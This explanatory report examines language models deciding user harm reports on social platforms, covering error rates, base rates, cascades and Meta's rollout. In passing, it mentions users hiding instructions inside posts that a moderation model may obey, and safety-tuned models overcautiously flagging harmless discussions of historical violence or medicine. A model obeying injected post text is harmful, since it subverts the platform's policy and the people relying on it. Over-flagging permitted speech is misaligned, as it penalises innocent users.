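# Using language models as first-line adjudicators of harm reports

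## What happens to a harm report, and how are decisions on it judged?

A harm report is a complaint that a post, an account or a person has broken a rule or the law. Users, organisations and automated systems all file reports, and users usually do so by picking a reason from a menu beside the post. Bluesky, a social network with about 41 million users, received 9.97 million reports from users in 2025 (Bluesky, 2026). The first-line adjudicator is whoever or whatever makes the first decision on a report, before any appeal. This used to be a human reviewer with some software to help, but platforms increasingly give the job to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

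Language models are attractive for this work largely because they are cheap. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), a study at Google, compared a human labelling service's list price of 8 cents an item with a language model's list price of a twentieth of a cent per thousand characters. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a move to such models over the next few years. Guidance on their use is still being developed. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, said its research on the subject was under way.

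The moderation tools that press coverage tends to group together as "AI" work in different ways. An older classifier is a program that engineers train for one task, such as spotting hate speech, on examples that people have already labelled. According to *Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024), changing a rule means relabelling the examples and training the classifier again, and a classifier built for one language or culture often does badly in another. A general language model is trained on a vast body of text, not for any particular set of rules. The platform puts its policy into the prompt, the written instruction that the model receives, and can change the policy by editing that text. The model can also write out reasons for a verdict, but it sometimes invents facts when it does. A guard model is a language model that developers have tuned specifically to label content as safe or unsafe.

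### The path of one report

Suppose a user, Mira, posts a photo, and another user, Jonas, comments, "See you Saturday. Bring a helmet." Mira reports the comment as a threat.

The reason she chooses can affect who reviews her report. In 2025, Bluesky replaced six broad reasons with 39 specific ones, which it uses to route each report to a specialist team. A model can sort reports at this stage by reading the comment and correcting a badly chosen reason.

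The platform could also have found the comment without Mira's report, through proactive scanning, in which software checks posts that nobody has reported. Scanning accounts for most removals on some large services. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview by the British communications regulator Ofcom, cites YouTube's figure that automated flagging first detected 93.7% of the videos it removed in early 2023. Unlike a scan, a report has an accuser, who may be right, mistaken or malicious, and it usually arrives after somebody has seen the post. Error rates for scanning therefore do not carry over to reports, or vice versa.

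The next step is triage, the sorting of reports by urgency or difficulty. Meta ranks items for human review by severity, by how fast people are sharing them, and by how likely they are to break a rule. Ofcom points out that taking reports in order of arrival would leave a dangerous viral post waiting behind trivial ones. Jonas's comment will often stay visible in the meantime. Hiding it at once would protect Mira sooner but penalise Jonas before anyone has judged the case.

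Thomas and colleagues describe two ways models can sort reports: moving cases that look serious to the front of the queue, and filtering out reports that look groundless so that people never see them. Most workflow diagrams treat filtering as sorting, but for Mira it is a decision, because she loses if the filter drops her report.

Next, a person or a model decides whether Jonas broke a rule. A model can decide alone. It can advise a human reviewer by highlighting words that might break the policy, though Thomas and colleagues warn that reviewers may then lean towards the model's view. It can also check a human's decision afterwards, with more reviewers voting if the two disagree. Many designs combine these roles and let the model act only when it is confident, passing the other cases to a human (escalation). This works only if the model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy, a property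 called calibration. Bluesky generally has human moderators review reports, but in 2025 it automated one narrow kind of first decision. When a user reports a list of accounts, software checks the list's title and description for toxic terms and, if it finds any, hides the list from everyone except its creator, who can edit the wording and appeal.

If Jonas did break a rule, the platform must choose a sanction. Removing the comment is a content decision, which affects one piece of text. Suspending or banning Jonas is an account decision, which also stops him from posting anything else there. The two need different evidence, since a ban for ordinary rudeness ought to rest on a pattern of behavior. Bluesky grades violations by severity and adds them up as strikes, with longer suspensions as strikes accumulate. It issued 13,192 temporary suspensions in 2025, 69% of them for a single day. It also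 uses a milder measure, labels that let each user choose whether to see a post, and its moderators labeled about 295,000 items "rude". A model may decide whether a rule was broken and leave the sanction to a fixed table of strikes, or it may recommend both the finding and the sanction.

Jonas should now receive a notice explaining what he did wrong, and on some services Mira should receive one telling her the outcome. A model can draft either notice. Jonas can normally appeal if the platform removes the comment, and Mira may be able to appeal if the platform leaves it up. Automattic's *EU Number of Appeals*, which covers the blogging site Tumblr, describes both kinds of appeal, and EU law requires both. A model can decide an appeal or advise on it, but Thomas and colleagues say that an appeal against a model's verdict should not go back to the same model. Bluesky sends every appeal to a human.

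Some users can then seek review by a body outside the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one such service, which upholds or overturns the platform's decision. The platform must engage in good faith, but the rulings are not binding and it may decline to carry them out.

### What the reported text leaves out

Without context, Jonas's comment could be a threat or an invitation to go cycling. The thread might make the meaning clear, for example if Mira's photo shows a new mountain bike. Their relationship might too, since the same words would mean something different from a brother than from a former partner she has blocked. His earlier messages to her and her earlier reports about him also matter.

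Thomas and colleagues found that some comments in their own data were hard to judge without context. Three of the researchers rechecked 100 comments that Google's reviewers, who had seen the surrounding page, had passed as harmless. Without the page, the researchers could not reach a judgement on 15 of them. One read "Shoot that dirtbag horse!", which might be a call to violence or a remark about a video game. Like Google's reviewers, Bluesky's moderators see context, reading the messages around a reported private message. They also check whether several reports against one account concern separate violations or a single incident. This question comes up often, since 72.9% of the accounts that users reported in 2025 drew more than one report.

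Local meaning is harder to supply. Huang borrows the example "William is such a Cheesehead". An American reader is likely to read it as an affectionate name for a supporter of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, while a Dutch reader may recognise a slur from the Second World War.

A model is limited to the case details the platform gives it. If the prompt contains only the comment, even a more capable model can only guess about Saturday and the helmet, though its guesses will be better. A human reviewer who sees only the comment is in much the same position, so comparing the two is fair only when both have the same facts.

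### Counting the errors

Suppose 10,000 reports arrive and 20% of them are valid (the base rate). A model decides all of them, and it is right on 90% of the valid reports and 90% of the invalid ones.

The model catches 1,800 of the 2,000 violators. The 200 it misses are false negatives, which harm people in Mira's position if the threat was real. It also sanctions 800 of the 8,000 users who did nothing wrong. These false positives harm people in Jonas's position if he only meant a bike ride. Of the 2,600 users the model sanctions, 800, or 31%, are innocent.

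Three standard measures describe this result. Recall is the share of real violations that the model catches (90%), precision is the share of its sanctions that are right (69%), and specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves alone (90%). With base rate b, recall r and specificity s, the share of sanctions that fall on harmless items is (1 − b)(1 − s) / [b·r + (1 − b)(1 − s)]. Changing the base rate but not the model gives the following results.

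| Valid reports | Violators caught | Violators missed | Innocent users sanctioned | Innocent share of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 50 | 950 | 68% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 200 | 800 | 31% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 10% |
| 70% | 6,300 | 700 | 300 | 5% |

The model is 90% accurate in every row, but in the top row, dismissing every report would be 95% accurate.

It matters a good deal which row of the table a platform is in, but outsiders can rarely tell. Jodel (2026), a social app, published figures of 675,077 reports of discrimination and violence in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2025 and 475,876 enforcements. These figures suggest a base rate near 70%, but only loosely, because several reports can concern one post and an enforcement need not begin with a report. Base rates are far lower in proactive scanning. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the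 view-based prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. At a base rate of 0.1%, the model in the table would catch 9 violators and sanction 999 innocent users.

Researchers often test on sets that are half violations and half harmless posts, which is the third row. Thomas and colleagues did so for their main experiments. Their best set-up for harassment had a precision of 86%, with recall of 96% and specificity of 84%. Put the same recall and specificity into a queue where 5% of reports are valid, and precision falls to about 24%. (This assumes that harmless posts in the queue are as easy to recognise as those in the test. Posts that somebody bothered to report may well be harder.)

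Many studies instead report AUROC, which applies to models that give each item a score rather than a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violating item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing models across datasets. But it cannot show how many innocent people a platform will punish, because that depends on both the base rate and the threshold, the score above which the platform acts. Suppose a stricter threshold catches only 70% of violators but spares 98% of the innocent. In the queue with a 5% base rate, wrongful sanctions fall from 950 to 190, and missed violators rise from 50 to 150. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, so choosing between them still requires a judgement about whom to protect.

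The choice of denominator can change the impression as much as the choice of measure. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. It said that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that fewer than one in 1,000 posts overall was removed by mistake. Both statements are true, but a user whose post was removed will care about the first. By the end of the first half of 2026, Meta put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These are Meta's own figures and cover all removals, whatever prompted them, and precision doesn't count violations that stayed up.

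### Who says what the right answer is?

All these measures compare the model's verdict with a reference label, the verdict that researchers treat as correct. The label is usually the majority verdict of human raters or an expert's decision, and it can be wrong. Thomas and colleagues rechecked 500 labels and judged that up to 2% of the comments labelled as violations were probably harmless, and that 8% of those labelled harmless probably broke a rule. They were not trained reviewers, so the true error rates may be lower.

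Even small rates of mislabelling can distort the false-positive count when valid reports are rare. If 8% of the 9,500 reports labelled invalid in the 5% queue were actually valid, 760 reports would be mislabelled. A model that catches 90% of real violations would flag 684 of them, and the scorer would wrongly count all 684 as false positives. Only 266 of the 950 apparent false positives would be real.

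Often, though, competent people disagree, and there is no mistake to correct. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million logged moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, where volunteers and simple bots enforce the rules. About one case in seven drew contradictory decisions from different moderators. Many of these disputes began when a bot, such as a word filter, removed a comment and a human restored it, but disputes among humans alone still made up about 7% of all actions. Trolling was roughly twice as common in disputed cases as in undisputed ones, which fits the point about context, since whether a comment is trolling depends on intent. The communities were mostly political, and the logs stop in November 2022, before language models could have influenced the moderators.

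Agreement looks even weaker when researchers select difficult cases. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people chose the better of two verdicts from models that had disagreed under Bluesky's rules. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

Whether a decision seems right also depends on who judges it. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, compared paid moderators with 863 registered users on ten real comments from AOL's comment sections. The professionals had blocked five. A majority of users would have left each of those five up, though only narrowly in one case, and would have removed one comment that the professionals had approved. The sample of comments was very small, and the users saw them without the thread. Still, a model trained to match either group would look poor to the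 other. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) cautions that which posts count as contested in Civil Comments, a public dataset of rated comments, reflects the raters' demographics and guidelines, and that another community might contest different posts.

Judging decisions against the written rules may not avoid these problems. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, tried this at Reddit, where both work. They took past moderation cases that both a model and humans had decided, and had a second language model judge whether the written rules could support the first model's decision. In about 80% of the cases where the first model had supposedly missed a violation, the second model found the decision defensible under the rules. In some of these cases the rules were ambiguous enough to allow either outcome, and in others the moderators had enforced an unwritten norm. In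 about 6% of decisions, the first model and the humans agreed on a verdict that no rule supported.

The 80% figure may be inflated, because the auditor was itself a language model and may have been lenient. The finding also doesn't show that the moderators were wrong, since a community may want its moderators to know its unwritten norms. It does show that agreeing with the moderators and following the rules are different targets, and that a model can do well on one while missing the other.

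Huang goes further and argues that accuracy is the wrong test for hard cases. Facebook once removed the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War, under its ban on child nudity. It later restored the picture for its historical importance. Two legitimate rules conflicted, and no reference label could have settled which should take priority. Huang argues that users in such cases can fairly demand good reasons and a chance to be heard. That seems right for the photograph, but Meta says that most of its cases are simple, and error counts still apply to those. It also matters whom those errors affect. As Huang points out, a system that is 99.99% accurate would still be troubling if the remaining errors fell mostly on one minority.

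## How do platforms use language models to decide reports today?

To have a language model judge Mira's report, the platform uses software to assemble a prompt from the written policy on threats, Jonas's comment, and any context the platform chooses to supply, such as the thread or the reason Mira picked from the menu. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a simpler prompt that contains only the policy and the content, and a fuller one that adds examples of posts that break the rule and posts that don't. The examples help the model distinguish violations from permitted posts.

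Different models also reach more consistent verdicts when the prompt defines its terms precisely, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Google researchers (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). For example, the prompt can define doxing as publishing somebody's private or identifying information without consent, instead of leaving each model to interpret the term.

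The model returns a label, such as "threat" or "no violation". The platform can also ask for a written reason and a measure of confidence. The model can state its confidence as a number, or the platform can calculate one, as TikTok does. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that TikTok's model must answer a question about a video with "yes" or "no". A language model scores every candidate word before producing one, and TikTok's software converts the scores for "yes" (y) and "no" (n) into a probability, e^y / (e^y + e^n). Scores of 2 and 0 give 88%. The number measures how strongly the model leans towards "yes", and it may be poorly calibrated. A one-word answer would also give Jonas no explanation.

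Ordinary software then applies a rule that turns the output into an action. A platform might remove comments that score above 95%, close reports about those that score below 5%, and send the rest to a person. It might require a higher score to ban an account. This rule can matter as much as the model. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company reduced mistaken removals in the United States partly by raising the thresholds of its automated systems.

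### Three designs

The quickest way for a platform to start is to give its policy to a general model, since nobody has to collect training examples. But *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that this is too unstable to rely on by itself. For example, users can hide instructions to the model inside a post, and the model may follow higher-ranking instructions over the platform's own. Kath and colleagues cite work in which the same model rated the same sentence harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another. They also say that chatbots trained to avoid harmful material may be too cautious and flag harmless discussions of historical violence or medicine.

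Alternatively, engineers can tune a model on past decisions. TikTok further trained LLaVA, an open model that can process images, on about 300,000 examples, a third of them videos with labels from the company's own moderation. In a test on 50,000 videos, tuning raised the best AUROC from 0.59 to 0.88. An older type of classifier scored 0.65, better than LLaVA without tuning. LLaVA was a small model even then, and today's large models would probably do much better untuned.

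A tuned model can learn patterns that nobody wrote into the policy, which helps if the patterns are sound. But updating it is slow, because a new rule turns some of the stored decisions into bad training examples. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) say in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, a paper from Meta, that collecting data, labelling it and retraining typically take weeks. They propose splitting the work between two models. One describes an advertisement and the web page it links to, and a smaller, text-only model compares the descriptions with the policy. After a rule change, engineers can retrain just the text-only model.

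Platforms can also train the text-only model on invented violations, since rewriting a video's description is much easier than faking a video. A version trained without any real violations scored within 0.2% of the fully trained version on F1, which combines precision and recall. However, the test covered only misleading advertisements, and the model cannot judge anything the descriptions leave out.

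Some developers instead train a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, to apply whatever policy it receives. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which anyone can download. They grew out of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) describes a related model, CoPE. Its developers, former Facebook employees Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti, trained it on examples of content judged under several different policies. That should push the model to follow the policy in the prompt, because relying on its own notion of harm would produce the same verdict under every policy.

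OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these scores:

| Model | Every policy right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (reasoning version) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
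| gpt-oss-120b (before tuning) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column look low partly because of how OpenAI counts correct answers. It gave each model several policies at once and marked an answer correct only if the model got every policy right for that text. OpenAI does not say how many policies it used, but if there were ten, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right for about 48% of texts, assuming its errors were independent. Tuning made a large difference on this test but a small one on the two public sets. ToxicChat consists of questions people asked a chatbot, so it is a poor stand-in for harm reports.

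OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these models. The models' written reasoning can misstate the policy, so a platform that pasted it into Jonas's notice might give him a false explanation.

A platform that uses a model of this kind can change a policy by editing the text and running a round of tests. Willner told a conference in 2025 that platforms currently develop policy "like designing airplanes without a wind tunnel", because a change takes months to reach retrained classifiers and outsourced reviewers. With a policy-reading model or a general one, a platform can run a draft rule over last month's reports and see which verdicts change before the rule affects anyone.

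### Cascades

TikTok users upload hundreds of millions of videos a day, so running a large model on all of them would be too expensive. The platform therefore uses a cascade. A lighter model first compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk videos and drops those that are not similar enough, which removes 97.5% of the traffic. The tuned language model judges the rest. Wang and colleagues report that this takes 1.5% of the computation needed to run the language model on every video. In a live trial on 12 types of violation, the system took 41% more enforcement actions, with higher precision.

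Later stages of a cascade cannot recover violations that the first stage drops. If the first stage forwards 95% of real violations and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the cascade catches 85.5% overall. Wang and colleagues drew their test videos from the first stage's output, so their accuracy scores leave out any violations that stage had dropped. They acknowledge that the system can miss violations in this way.

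TikTok's first stage sends whatever looks risky to the next stage. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a different kind of cascade, in which a small model answers when its confidence is high and passes on the other cases. The most accurate model is not always the best choice for the first stage. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, did well there despite mediocre results on its own, because it was better at checking its own answers.

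How much a cascade saves depends on how many cases are easy. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) paired a model of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion and tested them on chatbot safety data. The pair reached an F1 of 77.4% when the small model sent 43% of user prompts to the large one, and 81.1% when it sent 62%. Harm reports may resemble this case more than TikTok's, since the people who file them have already filtered out most of the obviously harmless material.

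Google has used another shortcut for advertisements, described in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024). It grouped similar ads, had a language model review one from each group, and copied the verdict to the others. This cut the number of reviews by a factor of more than 1,000 and caught twice the share of violations that an older model did. The method would suit large numbers of reports about copies of one scam. It would work badly for comments like Jonas's, which depend on context. Any mistake would also spread to the whole group.

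OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then examines that content. Even with this filtering, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning in some recent launches.

### Meta's rollout

Kath and colleagues sort the uses of language models into four stages. In labelling, the models write or label training examples for other classifiers. In detection, they judge cases that are too subtle for smaller models. In review and appeals, they summarise long threads for human reviewers, draft explanations, and collect the user's side of the story. In auditing, they probe the system for weaknesses and search past decisions for bias. The survey draws on published work and does not disclose Google's own practices. It mostly treats the models in the review stage as assistants to human reviewers, but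 Meta is giving them a much larger role.

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would use language models to give a second opinion on some content. By May it was also using them to remove items from human reviewers' queues when it was highly confident that the items broke no rule. Mira could lose her case to this kind of filtering. Meta had also decided to rely more on reports, and less on scanning, for less severe violations. In December, it said that newer models would improve its review "across reports" and reduce the need for people in areas that were easy to automate.

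The largest announcement came in March 2026, when Meta (2026) said that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Meta did not call these systems language models in the announcement, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on language models. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a system would take the lead only after it had consistently outperformed existing systems in all of Meta's tests, which include comparisons with its most experienced reviewers.

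Meta also said that people would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals of disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. If a model disables Jonas's account and he appeals, a person makes the final decision. But Meta made no equally specific promise about the decision to disable the account, or about an appeal over a single comment. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, writing as co-chairs of the Oversight Board, saw promise in the plan but urged Meta to publish its test results and called for independent oversight.

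By June, language models had replaced human reviewers on about half of Meta's review requests, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Both figures are shares of the requests that would otherwise have gone to a person, not of all moderation decisions or all user reports. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) omits that the target applies only to some types of content, and its headline presents a share of tasks as a share of staff.

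heise adds that Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. They ran on Google's Gemini until Meta told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

Meta credits language models with cutting the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook by roughly 30% between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. That drop is little evidence of how well the models decide reports, since prevalence also depends on scanning. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that in late November Meta was still defending the rollout, while employees complained to the Guardian about wrongful removals.

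### Other platforms and other uses

TikTok has documented its moderation technology in more detail than how it uses that technology on reports. The cascade scans new uploads. In August 2025 the company was laying off hundreds of moderators in Britain and Asia while relying more on AI, according to the OECD's *TikTok Lays Off Moderators, Increases Reliance on AI for Content Moderation* (2025). Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* puts removals in the last quarter of 2025 at 175.3 million videos. Automated systems took down 152.6 million of them (87%), and TikTok later reinstated 8.4 million videos. These figures do not separate language models from older classifiers. They also give little information about reports, since TikTok made 99.1% of the removals proactively. In a filing to the state of California, TikTok also said that it takes the vast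 majority of its action proactively, using both automated technology and human moderators.

Google uses a language model to vet social media posts for "Perspectives", a panel in its search results, and people check the model's output. As with the advertising system, the model decides what Google will show, and no user report prompts the decision.

On Reddit, people still do much of the work of deciding reports. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) describes volunteer moderators deciding what to do with each item in a queue, which is filled by user reports and by AutoModerator, a program that looks for preset patterns. The audit by O'Herlihy and Català shows that Reddit staff have at least studied language models' moderation decisions, but it does not show how many live reports such models decide.

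There is less evidence for Discord. It helped OpenAI test gpt-oss-safeguard before the model's release. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that Discord also founded ROOST, a $27 million nonprofit that builds shared safety tools, with OpenAI, Google and the games platform Roblox. Neither fact shows that Discord or Roblox lets a language model decide reports.

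The same designs can work outside social media, since a platform can put any written rule into a prompt. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could pick out posts about cheating and a review site could screen for fake reviews. Sony PlayStation has used language models at the labelling stage. At the conference Bernard covered, a PlayStation engineer said the company's classifiers tended to flag posts that celebrated minority groups. Sony had language models write more varied training examples, and the classifiers then made fewer such mistakes.

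In child protection, a wrong decision in either direction can do great harm. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta sent more than 2 million tips about child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that collects them. More than 1.6 million concerned shared photos and videos, and more than 486,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, which can require interpreting a conversation. Meta's figures do not show how many of the tips began with a user's report, or whether a language model helped to select them. Meta promised that people would play a key role in reports to law enforcement, but did not specify in its announcement whether these include tips to the center.

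## How accurate are the verdicts, and compared with whom?

Meta defends its rollout by saying its models make fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Outsiders cannot check this, because Meta has published only a few percentages from its tests. University researchers and other companies have published fuller results, in which a model's score depends heavily on which posts the researchers chose and whose verdicts they treated as correct.

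### Early tests on Reddit's rules

The first studies found that models missed too many violations. *LLM-Mod* (2024) gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, the rules of several Reddit communities and asked it whether each of 744 posts broke them. The model correctly passed 554 of the 600 acceptable posts (92.3%) but flagged only 62 of the 144 violations (43.1%). Overall, it was right on 83% of posts, compared with 81% if it had passed every post.

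GPT-3.5 did best when a post's wording clearly showed that it broke a rule. The community AskHistorians bans hypothetical questions, and the model caught one about what Alexander the Great would have conquered had he lived longer. It did badly when it had to work out what the writer believed. ChangeMyView requires people to hold the opinion they post, but the model approved a post praising running even though the writer attributed that view to a friend and had seen better results from lifting weights.

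The researchers could not get removed posts from Reddit, so they picked 36 violations by hand, wrote 47 themselves and had ChatGPT draft 61. The model did about equally badly on all three kinds. A bigger problem is that only two communities supplied both acceptable posts and violations, so some of the gap between 92% and 43% may come from differences between the communities' rules.

*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2024) avoided both problems by using moderators' real decisions. For each of 95 Reddit communities, GPT-3.5 was given the community's rules and 1,000 comments from 2016 and 2017, of which moderators had removed 500 and left up 500. In the median community, the model caught 39.8% of the removed comments, with a precision of 83%. This implies that it passed roughly 92% of the comments moderators had left up, a similar share to that in *LLM-Mod*.

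Accuracy varied widely between communities. It was 81.5% on a forum about films but 38.5% on askscience, where moderators often need outside knowledge to judge a comment. Today's models have far more scientific knowledge and would probably do better there.

Even early language models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more accurate than the older classifiers. On 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, half of them toxic, each model was right 73% of the time. Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google, was right 66% of the time at its best setting.

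### Whole traffic and reported posts

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but Kumar and colleagues' test of it is still instructive. They ran it first on balanced samples, then on live comments from 62 communities over five weeks in late 2023. Moderators in those communities removed about 2% of comments on average. Average precision fell from 83% on the balanced samples to 6.2% on the live comments, and recall fell from 43% to 29%. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90% because nearly all the live comments were harmless.

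The 6.2% is probably too low. Moderators don't read every comment, so some of the apparent false positives were violations that nobody had noticed. In an earlier study of a tool called Crossmod, Reddit moderators said they would have removed 95% of the flagged comments they had left up.

Even a very good model has trouble screening all of a site's traffic when violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses language models to estimate the share of views that go to violating posts. If that share is 0.1%, a model that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless views will still produce about one false alarm for every real detection.

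Pinterest can correct for this in its statistics. Suppose the model catches a share r of violations, wrongly flags a share f of harmless items, and labels a share m of all items as violating. The true share of violations is then (m − f) / (r − f). With r at 90%, f at 0.1% and m at 0.19%, the formula gives 0.1%. This correction works for totals but doesn't identify which flagged posts are harmless, so it would not help a user whose post was wrongly removed.

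Violations are more common among reported posts than in traffic as a whole, but the harmless posts among them may be harder to recognise. The study by Thomas and colleagues at Google is especially useful because it tested a model on both a balanced set and a live queue of reports.

The test set held 50,000 English comments, of which 10,000 violated each of four policies and 10,000 were harmless. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, judged comments against one policy at a time, with equal numbers of violations and harmless comments. The prompt included similar past cases with their verdicts. The table compares the model's verdicts with those of Google's human reviewers.

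| Policy | Accuracy | Violations caught | Harmless comments passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election misinformation | 98.2% | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Hate speech | 91.1% | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| Violent extremism | 91.1% | 89.7% | 92.5% |
| Harassment | 90.1% | 96.4% | 83.9% |

PaLM 2 missed little harassment but flagged too many comments, the opposite of GPT-3.5. It also did worse on longer comments, and half of the comments in the set had 11 words or fewer. Real platforms have far more policies than the four tested. When the researchers put all four into one prompt, without examples, accuracy on election misinformation dropped from 98% to 85%, probably because that policy came last.

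Thomas and colleagues then tried the model on a live queue of user reports covering more than 20 policies. It judged 2,700 items over 30 days without affecting any outcome, while human reviewers decided the same cases. About 90% of the reports were groundless. With its threshold set to catch 95.1% of the violations, the model could have cleared 41.5% of the queue.

At that base rate, about 270 of the 2,700 reports were valid. The model would have closed about 1,120 reports, including 13 valid ones, and left about 1,580 for people to review, including 257 valid ones. It would have closed about 46% of the groundless reports, whereas in the balanced tests, at about the same recall, it correctly classified 85% to 99% of the harmless comments.

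The prompt also contributed to the drop. To fit so many policies into it, Google had shortened them and made them deliberately broad. For example, a ban on dehumanising people because of their race might become a ban on mentioning anyone's race. This is reasonable for a filter, and saving reviewers two-fifths of their work may be worth losing 13 valid reports. But if the model had made the final decisions at the same threshold, it would have acted wrongly against about 1,320 posts to catch 257 that broke the rules.

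Newer models show a similar pattern on posts with images. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested models from 2026 on 4,000 Bluesky posts, in four sets of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations, unlabelled posts that closely resembled those, and posts by verified organisations. Two researchers judged every post under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled their disagreements. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.5, the best model on the random posts. The last column is calculated from the other three.

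| Posts | Actually violating | Precision | Violations caught | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 55% | 67% | about 1.5% |
| Resembling labelled posts | 34.6% | 80% | 87% | about 12% |
| Labelled by Bluesky | 83.7% | 88% | 97% | about 68% |

Precision was highest on the labelled posts, but most of them really were violations, and flagging every one would have given an F1 of 91%, against Gemini's 92%. When Bluesky had labelled a harmless post, Gemini usually repeated the mistake. Bluesky had already ruled against every post in this set, so the model's task was closer to deciding appeals than fresh reports. The middle row, where about a third of the posts broke a rule and the harmless ones looked suspicious, is probably a better guide to performance on a queue of reports.

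These numbers are rough because the labelled set included only about 163 harmless posts and the random set only about 27 violations. The researchers were also not professional moderators, and Bluesky may have been right in some of the cases they counted as its mistakes. On the random posts, Gemini caught far more of the violations than Bluesky's existing mix of software and human moderators, which had labelled only 12% of them. But all of Bluesky's labels on those posts were correct, while nearly half of Gemini's flags were wrong. GPT-5.6 did worse than Gemini, with 31% precision and 58% recall.

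Guard models did even worse. Llama Guard 4, which Meta tuned to check chatbot prompts and replies, had an F1 of 14% on the random posts, compared with 44% for the general model Meta built it from. Llama Guard also flagged 15% of the posts by verified organisations, although the researchers found nothing harmful there. It did better when given Bluesky's rules in place of its own, but still worse than the general model. A platform therefore can't assume that a model sold for safety is good at judging reports.

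The Bluesky test left out video, audio and conversation threads. Kumar and colleagues did include a small part of the thread when they retested 4,131 comments that GPT-3.5 had misjudged, showing the model the comment to which each one replied. The model corrected 35% of these errors, including 40% of the false positives but only 6% of the false negatives. Adding the earlier comment would help Jonas if his comment was innocent more than it would help Mira if it was a threat.

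However, they retested only the model's mistakes. With a yes-or-no verdict, any changed verdict on those cases counts as a correction, even if the change is random. The experiment could not show how many correct verdicts the added comment would have reversed.

### Compared with which humans?

Most of these studies use human decisions as the reference labels. Every disagreement then counts as an error by the model, so the results cannot show it to be more accurate than the people who made those decisions.

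Some of those disagreements are human mistakes. Thomas and colleagues reviewed 400 cases in which PaLM 2 and Google's reviewers had reached different verdicts, 100 for each policy. On hate speech, they sided with the model in 49 cases and with the reviewers in 43, and the rest lacked context. In one case, the model had caught a neo-Nazi code number that the reviewer had apparently missed. On violent extremism, they sided with the reviewers in 50 cases and with the model in 34.

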